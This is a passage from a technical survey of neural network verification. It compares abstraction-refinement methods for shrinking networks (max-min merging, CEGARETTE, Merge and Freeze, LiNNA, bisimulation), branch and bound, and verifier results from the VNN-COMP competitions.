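In the first set, the final networks were on average larger than the originals, because the preparatory splitting had quadrupled the number of hidden neurons. The final networks were still much faster to verify, presumably because many neurons remained merged.

The medians cover only queries that both versions solved. On the robustness queries, abstraction was several hundred times faster at the median, but it left 95 unsolved, compared with 7 for Marabou alone. A simple remedy would be to stop the loop after a short time and verify the original network instead. Elboher and colleagues also chose favourable robustness queries, using inputs for which the best advisory was far ahead of the second best and checking only whether the second could overtake it.

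### Reusing work from earlier queries

In the original loop, the verifier starts from scratch after every refinement. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* reuses some information from earlier runs. Marabou searches by case splitting. It looks for a counterexample in which a ReLU is active, then for one in which the ReLU is inactive. Suppose it finds that a merged neuron v of the inc type can't be active in any counterexample. If refinement splits v into v₁ and v₂, the verifier can skip the case where both are active.

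To see why, suppose that some input is a counterexample for the refined network and makes both v₁ and v₂ active. The coarser network's output is at least as high, so the input is a counterexample there too. It also makes v active, because v's incoming weights are maxima and its inputs are non-negative. But the verifier has already ruled out counterexamples with v active. The same argument applies to dec neurons, with "active" and "inactive" exchanged.

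The argument supports a stronger rule than the one in the paper. The pre-activation of v is at least as large as those of v₁ and v₂, so if v is inactive, both of them are. The verifier can then set both to inactive, which leaves one combination of states to search instead of three.

The rule applies only if the verifier has made matching case splits in both searches. In all later layers, it must also have set every inc neuron to active and every dec neuron to inactive. Otherwise, the higher values in the coarser network could put a later neuron in a different state from the one the search assumed. Checking these conditions requires changes to the verifier, whereas the original loop works with any verifier that returns counterexamples.

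The improvement was modest. On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit, timeouts fell from 125 to 102. The new version was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119, ignoring differences of up to five seconds. It visited an average of 5.6 search states per query instead of 7.2, so there was little repeated work to save. The additional bookkeeping took 82 of the average query's 885 seconds.

### Tightening the property

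Merging raises the network's output, so one could compensate by raising the property's threshold too. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* calls this approach CEGARETTE. Its example network computes 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x), and the property is that the output never exceeds 800 for x between 20 and 21. Max-min merging gives 7·ReLU(10x). On this interval, the original output lies in [680, 714] and the merged output in [1400, 1470], so a verifier would reject the property on the merged network.

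CEGARETTE computes a lower bound ℓ on the merged network's output and an upper bound u on the original's. If ℓ > u, merging has raised every output by at least d = ℓ − u, so the verifier can use the threshold c + d in place of c. Here d = 1400 − 714 = 686, and the new threshold is 1486. The merged network's output never exceeds this threshold, which proves the original property.

However, this calculation can't prove anything that u doesn't already prove. If u ≤ c, the original network satisfies the property and no abstract query is needed, as in the example, where u = 714 and c = 800. If u > c and d is positive, every output of the merged network is at least ℓ = u + d, which exceeds c + d, so every input is a counterexample and the query gives no useful information. Tightening would be more useful if d came from directly analyzing the difference between the two networks on the same input,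 because the result would no longer depend on u.

In the experiments, CEGARETTE finished 2,674 queries and the original loop 1,618. On ACAS Xu, the numbers were 851 and 397. CEGARETTE's result there depended heavily on how it computed its bounds. With interval propagation it finished 397 queries, exactly as many as the original loop, which does no tightening. It finished 833 with DeepPoly and 851 with a symbolic method that is less precise than DeepPoly but faster. The gain therefore probably comes from bounding the original network's output. Checking whether u ≤ c before building any abstract network would probably be at least as effective.

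The results were also mixed. On an MNIST network with 15 hidden layers, CEGARETTE finished 529 queries and the original loop finished 595. The original loop was faster on 272 of the ACAS Xu queries that both solved, and CEGARETTE was faster on 115.

### Merging and freezing

Liu and colleagues change the abstraction itself. They divide neurons only into inc and dec, so the preparatory splitting at most doubles the network's size. They also add an operation called Freeze, which replaces an inc neuron with its upper bound over the input region, or a dec neuron with its lower bound. The resulting constant moves into the biases of the next layer. In the running example, deleting z3 is the same as freezing it, because z3 is a dec neuron with a lower bound of 0.

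At each step, their algorithm picks the neuron with the smallest estimated value, the midpoint of its bounds. It then chooses between freezing this neuron and merging it with another, based on an estimate of the lost accuracy. The estimate for freezing is the distance from the midpoint to the constant. The estimate for merging is the sum of both neurons' estimated values, each multiplied by the relative change in its incoming weights. On [0, 1], the possible steps compare as follows.

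| Step | abstract network | estimated loss | largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| merge z1 and z2 | 4x − z3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| freeze z1 at 1 | 1 + 2x − z3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| freeze z2 at 2 | x + 2 − z3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| freeze z3 at 0 | 3x | 0.5 | 3 |

Freezing z1 gives the true maximum of 2 because the error it causes is largest at x = 0, where the output is small. The estimates don't account for where the error occurs, and three of the steps tie at 0.5.

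Freezing also limits the guarantee to the region used for the bounds. At x = 2, outside this region, the network with z1 frozen outputs 2, but the original outputs 3. In the lemma for Freeze, the over-approximation holds "for each input x", which can only mean each input in the region.

Split undoes a merge, and Recover restores a frozen neuron. The algorithm scores each possible step on the counterexample. For Recover, the score is the difference between the neuron's true value and the constant that replaced it. For Split, it is the difference between the sum of the original neurons' values and the merged neuron's value. Using the sum is a strange choice. If two identical neurons both output 5, merging them is exact, but undoing the merge still scores |10 − 5| = 5. Comparing each original neuron with the merged one separately would avoid this.

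#### Timings with two verifiers

Liu and colleagues tested their tool with Marabou on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and a CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 100 neurons. They used 25 images for the first network and 12 for the second, with a limit of 10 hours per query.

| Network | perturbation | solved alone | solved with abstraction | mean time alone | mean time with abstraction |
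|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02 | 25 | 25 | 60 s | 100 s |
| MNIST | 0.03 | 22 | 25 | 7,085 s | 972 s |
| MNIST | 0.04 | 15 | 25 | 17,063 s | 2,458 s |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 7 | 20 | 28,465 s | 8,057 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 12 | 12 | 8,824 s | 1,582 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 4 | 8 | 28,516 s | 12,545 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 0 | 7 | 36,000 s | 15,242 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.004 | 0 | 7 | 36,000 s | 15,201 s |

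Abstraction made the easiest MNIST queries slower and the harder ones much faster. The mean times count each unsolved query as 10 hours. At a perturbation of 0.003, five unsolved queries account for 15,000 seconds of the 15,242-second mean, so the seven solved ones took about seven minutes each on average.

The choice of verifier could matter more than using abstraction. Planet, another exact verifier, solved all 100 MNIST queries without abstraction. At a perturbation of 0.05, it took 1,276 seconds on average, whereas Marabou with abstraction took 8,057 seconds and left five queries unsolved. Adding abstraction cut Planet's time to 586 seconds. On CIFAR-10, Planet solved one of 48 queries without abstraction and 21 with it.

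Liu and colleagues also ran Elboher and colleagues' tool on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries per perturbation size, with a one-hour time limit. Both tools used Marabou.

| Perturbation | solved: Merge and Freeze | solved: original loop, early stop | solved: original loop, full merging | mean times, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 | 892 | 884 | 50, 629 and 1,373 s |
| 0.02 | 881 | 815 | 731 | 88, 1,185 and 1,980 s |
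| 0.03 | 893 | 497 | 368 | 105, 2,331 and 2,836 s |
| 0.04 | 886 | 327 | 233 | 169, 2,742 and 3,035 s |

The speed-up of "11.6–26.6 times" in the abstract is based only on the smallest perturbation, with one subtracted from each time ratio. Across the whole table, the time ratios range from about 13 to 28. At the smallest perturbation, however, the original loop with early stopping solved four more queries.

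In these tests, early stopping was better than full merging, the opposite of what Elboher and colleagues found. With full merging, the final networks were also much larger, averaging 684 to 828 hidden neurons, whereas Elboher and colleagues reported a mean of 104 neurons on their robustness queries. The difference may come from the queries, since theirs used inputs selected for a large margin and compared only two advisories. With Merge and Freeze, the final networks had 210 to 271 hidden neurons, compared with 300 in the original network. This small reduction is probably not the main reason for the speed-up over the original loop, whose final networks were two to three times the size of the original network.

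### When refinement is certain to make progress

A refined network is nested in the coarser one if its output set lies within the coarser network's on every input in the region. For networks that only raise the output, this means N(x) ≤ N̄′(x) ≤ N̄(x), where N̄′ is the refined network. With nesting, refinement never introduces new counterexamples, and anything proved on the coarser network also holds on the refined one. The earlier argument for reusing case splits relied on nesting.

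Elboher and colleagues state that every refinement step is nested, but this depends on the order of the merges. Within one layer, the order doesn't matter, as described earlier. Between adjacent layers, it does. Suppose that

v₁ = v₂ = ReLU(x), v₃ = ReLU(v₁), v₄ = ReLU(v₂), y = v₃ + v₄,

so y = 2x for positive x. If we merge v₁ with v₂ and then v₃ with v₄, the output is still 2x. If we now separate v₁ and v₂ but keep v₃ and v₄ merged, the incoming weights of the merged neuron are max(1, 0) and max(0, 1). It receives v₁ + v₂ = 2x, and the network outputs 4x. This network is still an over-approximation, but it is coarser than before the "refinement".

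Liu and colleagues use a dependency graph to prevent this problem. A merge depends on earlier merges in adjacent layers and on any merges that produced the neurons it combines. The algorithm can undo a merge only if no remaining merge depends on it. In the example, it must separate v₃ and v₄ first, which leaves the output at 2x. Alternatively, one could always compute the weights as if the later layers had been merged first. The starting network would then output 4x, and no split would raise the output.

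Frozen neurons need a similar rule. Suppose again that w = ReLU(y − 2) follows the running example. Since w is always zero on [0, 1], we can freeze it at zero. If we also freeze z3 at zero, y becomes 3x. Recovering w before z3 then gives w = ReLU(3x − 2), which reaches 1, so the refined network has a higher output than the coarser one. The dependency graph requires recovering z3 first because we froze w using a bound from the original network, and w can exceed that bound while an earlier layer is still abstract.

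The same example applies to the interval biases of Ladner and Althoff. Deleting neurons there gives nested networks if refinement meets three conditions:

- The refined network deletes only neurons that the coarser one also deleted.
- The intervals of these neurons are no wider than before.
- Every restored neuron stays within its old interval, given the deletions that remain in earlier layers.

Under these conditions, restoring a neuron replaces an interval with values from inside it, so every later layer computes a subset of its previous values. Starting again with a smaller tolerance doesn't guarantee this. In one of Ladner and Althoff's ReLU experiments, a smaller tolerance left fewer neurons, so the resulting network must have lost some neurons that were kept at the larger tolerance.

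Nesting is also useful for computing provable explanations. A provable explanation is a set of input features, such as pixels, whose values guarantee the network's classification even if all other features change. An algorithm can find such a set by fixing every feature and then releasing them one at a time, keeping a feature released if a verifier proves that the class can't change. If the verifier uses an abstract network and a proof fails, the algorithm refines the network and tries again. With nested networks, features released at a coarse level can stay released, so the explanation can only shrink as refinement continues.

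### Restoring neurons in LiNNA

Chau and colleagues also describe their procedure as refinement, but they define a counterexample as any input that the abstract and original networks label differently. They restore removed neurons until the labels agree.

To restore a neuron, LiNNA subtracts the neuron's contribution from the outgoing weights of the basis neurons and restores its original outgoing weights. In the running example, the abstract network was 2.2·z1, and z3 had contributed −0.8 to that weight. Restoring z3 raises the weight to 3 and gives 3·z1 − z3, which is exact. If neurons have been removed from the previous layer, LiNNA must also adapt the restored neuron's incoming weights to that layer's basis. It doesn't refit the linear combinations for the other removed neurons, even though the restored neuron could help approximate them.

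Chau and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the neuron:

- The difference-guided rule restores the neuron whose true value differs most from its linear combination on the counterexample. In the running example at x = 0.5, the difference is 0 for z2 and 0.4 for z3, so it restores z3.
- The gradient-guided rule also considers the effect on the output. It simulates one training step that would bring the abstract network's output closer to the original's, and favours neurons whose restoration would change their values in the same direction.
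- The look-ahead rule tries restoring each neuron in turn and keeps the one that brings the output closest to the original's.

The printed formula for the gradient-guided rule doesn't quite match this description. It multiplies a linear combination's error after the simulated step by its error before the step. For a small step, this product is almost the square of the difference used by the first rule, so both rules would usually choose the same neuron. The experiments found clear differences between the rules, so the implementation probably uses the change caused by the step.

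Chau and colleagues halved several MNIST networks and collected 1,000 counterexamples for each. Look-ahead needed to restore the fewest neurons, with a median of one or two per counterexample. The gradient-guided rule needed noticeably more, and the difference-guided rule needed the most. Median times on four networks were 0.02 to 0.03 seconds for the difference-guided rule, 0.05 to 0.08 for the gradient-guided rule and 1.1 to 2.4 for look-ahead. The means are less informative because a few runs took hours. Chau and colleagues suspect a problem with the machine in at least one case.

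The ranking changed when Chau and colleagues measured accuracy on test images. They reduced a network with five layers of 100 neurons by 20 to 90%, then restored 10% of the neurons. With the difference-guided rule, the result was more accurate than reducing the network directly to the same size. The other two rules performed worse than the difference-guided rule and similarly to each other. Look-ahead mostly restores neurons in the first hidden layer, and correcting one image's label with as few neurons as possible may do little for other images. Chau and colleagues attribute the advantage over direct reduction to the fact that refinement can optimise for the inputs at hand, while the original reduction used training data. Part of the gain may therefore come from the additional inputs rather than from reducing the network and then restoring neurons.

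These repairs don't prove anything about an input region, because agreement on one image doesn't guarantee agreement on a slightly changed one. The repaired networks also don't have to be nested, and a repair can increase the error, because LiNNA's errors can have either sign and cancel. Suppose a network has two copies of z3 with outgoing weights 1 and −1, and LiNNA replaces both with 0.8·z1. The two errors cancel exactly, but restoring only one copy leaves the other's error, so the output is off by up to 0.4 on [0, 1]. Max-min merging avoids this because all its errors raise the output.

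### Splitting cases instead of neurons

Linear bounds can be too loose even when no neurons have been removed. The usual way to refine them is branch and bound, which leaves the network unchanged and divides the query into cases.

1. Compute bounds on the output. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and create one case in which its pre-activation is at most zero and another in which it is at least zero.
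3. In each case, replace the ReLU with the exact linear function, zero or h, and recompute the bounds.
4. Repeat for every case that is still undecided, until all cases are proved or one contains a genuine counterexample.

In the running example, linear bounds with slope 0 for z3 gave [0, 3]. Splitting z3 at x = 0.5 makes y linear on each half, so the bounds become [0, 1.5] and [1.5, 2], which are both exact.

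With one input, the split simply cuts the interval in two. With many inputs, it cuts the region along a slanted plane, which separate limits on each input can't express. β-CROWN includes the new constraint by adding a multiple of it to the bound. In the case where 2x − 1 ≤ 0, y equals 3x and the term −β(2x − 1) is never negative for β ≥ 0, so

y ≤ 3x − β(2x − 1) = (3 − 2β)x + β.

The maximum over [0, 1] is 3 with β = 0 and 1.5 with β = 1.5. The second value is the exact maximum for this case, even though the calculation still uses the whole interval. As with the slopes in α-CROWN, any permitted β gives a valid bound, so a verifier can use gradient steps to search for a good one.

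In the worst case, the search must split all k unstable neurons, which gives 2ᵏ cases. Restoring neurons in a merged network takes at most as many steps as there were merges, but each step ends in a query that may require exponentially many cases. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* notes that many leading verifiers use case splitting, including the one inside its refinement loop.

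Branch and bound can't correct errors from merging neurons. In the merged network 2·ReLU(2x) − z3, splitting z3 gives an output of 4x on [0, 0.5] and 2x + 1 on [0.5, 1]. The maximum is still 3, which is exact for the merged network but too high for the original. Proving y ≤ 2.5 therefore requires restoring z1 and z2.

### Searching beyond single steps

Refining one neuron at a time can be slow even when a small, exact abstraction exists. Suppose a merged neuron represents two neurons with incoming weight 4 and eight with incoming weight 1, all with the same non-negative input x and an outgoing weight of 1. Their true contribution is 16x, but the merged neuron contributes 40x. Splitting off one of the neurons with weight 4 changes nothing, because the other keeps the group's maximum at 4. Splitting off a neuron with weight 1 lowers the contribution only to 37x. A method that always takes the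 best single split would separate all eight neurons with weight 1 and end up with nine neurons, whereas dividing the group by weight gives an exact result with two. The refinement operation of Elboher and colleagues allows such a division, but their heuristic splits off only one neuron at a time. They list splits into groups of arbitrary size as future work.

One could also search over the weights of the merged neuron directly. In the running example, 2·ReLU(wx) − z3 is an over-approximation on [0, 1] whenever w ≥ 1.5. Max-min merging allows only w = 2, and refining that merge restores both neurons. The largest output is 2w − 1, so gradient descent would lower w to the limit of 1.5, where the merged network is exact and needs no refinement.

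Such a search has to enforce soundness separately, because the merged weights are no longer maxima or minima. Averaging the original weights happens to work for z1 and z2, but it fails for ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose average incoming weight is zero. The merged network would output 0 everywhere, although the original outputs |x|.

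## What the comparisons show about size, tightness and time

Most researchers chose their own networks and verifiers to test their methods, so their figures are hard to compare. Chau and colleagues used LiNNA, DeepAbstract and δ-bisimulation to remove increasing shares of the neurons from the same networks, then measured how accurately the smaller networks classified test images not used in training or abstraction.

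### Accuracy at the same size

On an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, LiNNA was the most accurate method at every reduction rate, and DeepAbstract was more accurate than bisimulation. On a FashionMNIST network of the same size, bisimulation's accuracy fell rapidly from a reduction of 40%, while LiNNA's stayed stable up to 60%.

Both methods did better on wider layers. On MNIST networks with four layers of at least 400 neurons, LiNNA could remove 80% of the neurons, and bisimulation 55%, without a significant loss of accuracy. With exactly 400 neurons per layer, LiNNA keeps 320 of the 1,600 neurons and bisimulation keeps 720. On FashionMNIST networks with six layers, LiNNA could remove about 50% of the neurons when each layer had 50 and about 70% when each had 200. The wider network still kept more neurons in total (360 instead of 150), as with DeepAbstract. All these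 limits are approximate because Chau and colleagues did not define a significant loss.

As the number of 100-neuron layers grew, LiNNA's accuracy at a given reduction rate rose slightly and varied little between networks, while bisimulation's fell slightly and varied a lot.

The methods differ in the information they use (weights or activations) and in how they replace a neuron (with a single representative or a linear combination). A further test on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons separates these two differences.

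| | single representative | linear combination |
|---|---|---|
| weights | bisimulation | LiNNA on weights |
| activations | DeepAbstract | LiNNA on activations |

Both methods in the lower row were more accurate than both in the upper row. With activations, linear combinations were better than single representatives. With weights, bisimulation was better at low reduction rates and linear combinations at high ones.

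This reversal probably occurs because, at low reduction rates, bisimulation merges only neurons whose weights and biases are nearly equal, and such neurons take similar values on any moderate input. A linear combination can match a neuron's weights exactly and still give the wrong activation. At high reduction rates, bisimulation has to merge neurons with very different weights, while a linear combination can still use several neurons.

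The test doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the information each method uses, because DeepAbstract and bisimulation also group neurons differently. No implementation of bisimulation existed, so Chau and colleagues wrote their own. Their implementation measures the distance between two neurons by the largest difference in any incoming weight or bias, repeatedly joins the closest groups, and keeps a random neuron from each group. Running the same clustering algorithm on weight vectors and on activation vectors would isolate the effect better.

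Chau and colleagues' implementation may also understate what bisimulation can do. A randomly chosen representative can lie at the edge of its group, which could explain some of the variation between networks. The program doesn't rescale neurons before comparing them, so it treats exact multiples such as z1 and z2 as different. On CIFAR-10, they could not find a suitable δ for some reduction rates, so the bisimulation results there are incomplete. LiNNA was more accurate wherever they had results for both methods.

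All the networks were fully connected, and the three-layer MNIST network has about 100,000 weights. These results therefore provide little evidence about convolutional networks, where many neurons share the same weights.

### Time to build the abstract network

Chau and colleagues also timed each method over a range of reduction rates. These are the median times in seconds for MNIST networks, where 3 × 100 means three hidden layers of 100 neurons.

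| Network | LiNNA, variance | LiNNA, greedy | DeepAbstract | bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 1.5 | 56 | 187 | 1.1 |
| 5 × 100 | 2.2 | 120 | 1,142 | 1.4 |
| 7 × 100 | 3.0 | 230 | 2,419 | 1.8 |
| 4 × 50 | 1.4 | – | – | 0.9 |
| 4 × 200 | 2.0 | – | – | 2.5 |
| 4 × 400 | 2.6 | – | – | 5.8 |

Bisimulation was the fastest method for layers of 100 neurons, but with 200 neurons per layer it was already slower than LiNNA with the variance heuristic, although the main text describes it as the fastest. The variance heuristic only ranks the neurons, while the clustering step compares pairs of them, and the number of pairs rises from about 5,000 in a layer of 100 neurons to about 80,000 in a layer of 400.

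DeepAbstract probably spends most of its time searching for the number of clusters in each layer, since it has to test the network's accuracy at every step. When Ashok and colleagues chose the numbers in advance, clustering and merging took only 13 seconds on a larger network with six layers of 300 neurons.

### Accuracy and tightness

Chau and colleagues measured accuracy because they wanted the abstract network to imitate the whole classification process, not to preserve a single property. They did not attach a verifier. They argue that a comparison with the method of Elboher and colleagues would mainly test the verification tools behind the two abstractions.

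Using the same verifier for every method avoids this problem. LiNNA, DeepAbstract and bisimulation all produce ordinary networks, so any verifier that accepts the original can also run on the reduced ones. Carrying a proof back to the original network is harder, because LiNNA and DeepAbstract measure their errors only on samples.

The running example shows how far accuracy and tightness can diverge. Suppose the network labels an input "high" when y exceeds 1, which happens for every x above 1/3. The following table gives the share of the interval [0, 1] on which each abstract network assigns the same label as the original. The last column gives the range of the abstract output, widened on both sides by the largest error on [0, 1] so that it must contain the original output.

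| Change to the network | abstract output | same label | largest error | guaranteed range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete z3 | 3x | 100% | 1 | [−1, 4] |
| replace z1 with z2 | 4x − z3 | 92% | 1 | [−1, 4] |
| LiNNA, keeping only z1 | 2.2x | 88% | 0.4 | [−0.4, 2.6] |
| replace z3 with z1 | 2x | 83% | 0.5 | [−0.5, 2.5] |
| replace z2 with z1 | 2x − z3 | 33% | 1 | [−1, 2] |

Deleting z3 changes no labels, because z3 is positive only where the output is already well above 1, but the resulting network has one of the two widest guaranteed ranges. Replacing z2 with z1 gives the wrong label on two thirds of the interval, because the output never exceeds 1, but the upper bound of 2 is the true maximum. Proving y ≤ 2.5 requires either the least accurate network in the table or the one that replaces z3 with z1.

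A one-sided error bound would tighten some of these ranges. For example, deleting z3 can only raise the output, so the upper bound drops to 3. But accuracy on test images shows neither the direction of the errors nor their size.

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of agreement with the original network. The reduced network and the original can both be 97% accurate and still disagree on up to 6% of the images if they make mistakes on different ones.

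The lifting experiment of Ashok and colleagues shows the same gap on a real network. DeepPoly verified 196 images on a merged network, but none of the proofs carried over to the original. Chau and colleagues conclude that activations are preferable to weights because they allow larger reductions with similar behaviour. Their experiments support this conclusion for accuracy, but don't show which of the two gives tighter bounds over an input region.

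### The methods side by side

The next table lists the main methods from the previous sections. Each reduction figure is the share of neurons removed, converted where the original paper gives the share kept. The last column lists the other rows whose results come from the same experiment. Results from different experiments involve different networks, input regions or measures, so ranking them against each other would be misleading.

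| Method | Information used | Inputs covered by the guarantee | What researchers measured | Result | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN (Xu and colleagues) | ranges over a region | the region | mean time per query with branch and bound, deepest CIFAR-10 network | 82 s, no neurons removed | none |
| Max-min merging (Elboher and colleagues) | weights | all, if values entering the merged layer are non-negative | ACAS Xu queries solved within an hour, perturbation 0.04 | 327 of 900 | Merge and Freeze |
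| Merge and Freeze (Liu and colleagues) | weights and ranges over a region | the region | the same queries | 886 of 900 | max-min merging |
| Interval weights (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal) | weights | all | upper output bound with two abstract neurons | varied by a factor of two between groupings | none |
| Abstract neural networks (Sotoudeh and Thakur) | weights | all, for suitable activation functions | no verification times | – | none |
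| δ-bisimulation (Prabhakar) | weights | all, but the bound grows with the input | neurons removed without significant loss of accuracy, at least 400 per layer | 55% | LiNNA on activations |
| LiNNA on activations (Chau and colleagues) | activations on samples | only the samples | the same measure | 80% | δ-bisimulation |
| LiNNA on weights (Chau and colleagues) | weights | no proven bound | accuracy on MNIST, 5 × 100 | lower than both methods based on activations | none |
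| DeepAbstract (Ashok and colleagues) | activations on samples | only the samples | proofs lifted after removing 14.7% | 195 of 200 images | none |
| Interval biases (Ladner and Althoff) | ranges over a region | the region | neurons removed with every proof preserved, ReLU network on MNIST | 72% | none |
| Lossless compression (Serra and colleagues) | stable neurons | all possible images | neurons removed, small weight penalty | 15% | none |
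| Network reduction (Zhong and colleagues) | stable neurons | the region | speed-up of α,β-CROWN | about 1.5 times | none |
| GINNACER (Manino and colleagues) | weights and ReLU states at one input | all | width of output intervals | several orders of magnitude narrower than two other global methods | none |

In both comparable pairs, the method with the narrower guarantee has the better result. LiNNA removes more neurons than bisimulation, but its guarantee covers only its samples. Merge and Freeze solves more queries than max-min merging, but its guarantee covers only one input region. This is expected, because a method that has to allow for fewer inputs can simplify more. However, two pairs are weak evidence, and the methods in each pair also differ in other ways.

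The two highest reduction figures, 80% for LiNNA and 72% for interval biases, were obtained under different criteria. LiNNA preserved a network's accuracy on ordinary images. With interval biases, the verifier could still prove everything it had proved on the original network, for small perturbations of one image at a time. The 72% figure depends heavily on the perturbation size.

The results also depend on how well each algorithm searches for neurons to merge. *Learning DNN Abstractions using Gradient Descent* (2024) argues that existing abstraction-refinement techniques explore only some of the possible abstract networks and may miss the best one. If so, a merging method's poor results may be due to its search rather than the type of abstraction. Results with interval weights varied twofold between random groupings of neurons, which supports this view.

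### Does it help to shrink a network first?

The most direct test is to run the same verifier with and without a reduction. The studies that did this are from 2023 or earlier, and they generally found a speedup on hard queries. The size of the speedup seems to depend on the verifier. On the hardest MNIST queries of Liu and colleagues, abstraction reduced mean time by a factor of about 3.5 for Marabou and about 2.2 for Planet, the faster verifier. Zhong and colleagues measured an average speedup of about 1.5 times with α,β-CROWN, but they used different networks and a different type of reduction.

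Removing stable neurons helps a verifier based on linear bounds less, because these neurons add to its computation time but don't reduce its precision. Graphics processors also compute bounds for many neurons at once, so a network with a tenth of the neurons may take well over a tenth of the time.

#### What the leading verifiers use

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares complete verification tools on the same queries and on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks. A tool receives 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each incorrect one. The best tool on each benchmark then scores 100 and the others score proportionally, so the highest possible total is 1,600.

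The last column adds the rankings from the following year, when 13 tools took part, as reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

| Tool | score in 2025 | properties reported to hold | counterexamples found | place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 4 |
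| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 3 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 6 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 5 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 12 |

A new tool, Vibecheck, took second place in 2026.

According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools seem to be converging on linear bounds computed on graphics processors, combined with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN optimises the slopes of its linear bounds, splits cases and adds cutting planes. For small networks, it can also use mixed-integer programming. The tool's 2026 description lists the same techniques and includes no step that merges or removes neurons.

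None of the seven tool descriptions from 2025 mentions such a step either. Three use the word "abstraction", but in a different sense. nnenum, for example, uses several levels of over-approximation for the sets of values that pass through an unchanged network.

CORA is the most informative case because it includes Ladner and Althoff's interval-bias method. Its 2025 competition entry encloses outputs with zonotopes, splits both inputs and neurons, and repeatedly narrows down the part of the input region that might be unsafe. The entry's description does not mention network reduction. Such descriptions are short and could omit a step, but the developers evidently did not consider reduction a main feature of their entry.

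α,β-CROWN's lead over CORA was much larger for proofs (567) than for counterexamples (136). Tight bounds matter most for proofs, so the difference may partly reflect CORA's use of zonotopes. But CORA also took part in only 14 of the 16 benchmarks, and the tools differ in many other ways. Its place in the ranking is therefore not evidence for or against network reduction.

In 2025, the winning team added Clip-and-Verify to α,β-CROWN. This method leaves the network unchanged and shrinks the set of inputs that the verifier still has to examine. It discards parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample and uses what remains to tighten the bounds inside the network. The team reports that it reduced problem size and total running time by more than half when verifying the stability of neural controllers.

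#### How the rules affect reduction

The competition's rules give developers little reason to add a reduction step. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 competition awarded a bonus for speed, so a reduction that makes verification 1.5 times faster helps only on queries that would otherwise narrowly miss the time limit.

The time limits also leave little time for preparation. In 2025, the limit was 116 seconds for ACAS Xu queries, 100 seconds for CIFAR-100 and 20 seconds for a sentence classification benchmark. DeepAbstract's median of 187 seconds for the smallest MNIST network would exceed all three. LiNNA and bisimulation would finish in time on networks of that size.

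Tools must also handle each query separately, with a preparation script that runs for each one. An abstraction that holds for every input therefore loses its main advantage, that many queries can share it. Kaulen and colleagues mention a batch-processing mode as an idea for future competitions. Such a mode could make it worthwhile to spend several minutes on one good abstract network.

The penalty for incorrect answers is another obstacle for methods based on samples. One incorrect answer cancels the points from fifteen correct ones, so a tool that used sampled errors to claim extra proofs would lose points overall if more than one in sixteen of those claims were wrong.

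SobolBox illustrates this risk, although it doesn't use abstract networks. It samples the input region, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports that a property holds if no violation appears. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". Under the main scoring rules, SobolBox had 1,122 such answers accepted and 55 results marked incorrect. When the organisers also accepted counterexamples that missed the exact condition by up to 10⁻⁶, the number of incorrect results rose to 437. Some of the disputed properties may hold in exact arithmetic, since this tolerance slightly loosens the definition of a violation. But the outputs came too close to a violation for sampling alone to determine whether those properties hold.

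#### Making a network harder to verify

Relusplitter, a benchmark in the 2025 extended track, provides indirect evidence that redundant neurons matter even for current verifiers. It takes an existing query and replaces stable neurons in the network with unstable ones, which makes the network harder to verify without changing the function it computes. The queries come from earlier benchmarks, including ACAS Xu and MNIST, and the modified versions have three times the time limit.

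The neuron z1 from the running example shows how such a change can work. On [0, 1], z1 equals x and is stable. One can write the same value with two unstable neurons:

x = 0.5 + ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x).

At x = 0.5, both ReLUs are zero. But the triangle relaxation allows each to independently take any value from 0 to 0.25, so the computed z1 can range from 0.25 to 0.75. The verifier has lost precision on a neuron that previously needed no approximation, and may have to split cases to recover that precision.

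Methods that remove only stable neurons can't reverse this change, because both new neurons are unstable. Deleting them and adding their intervals to the next layer's bias would be sound but even looser, since each interval is [0, 0.5] regardless of x. Applying the identity ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h) = h would reverse the change exactly for every input. The best approach to reduction for current verifiers is therefore to look for exact relations between unstable neurons, which can both tighten the linear bounds and reduce the number of cases.
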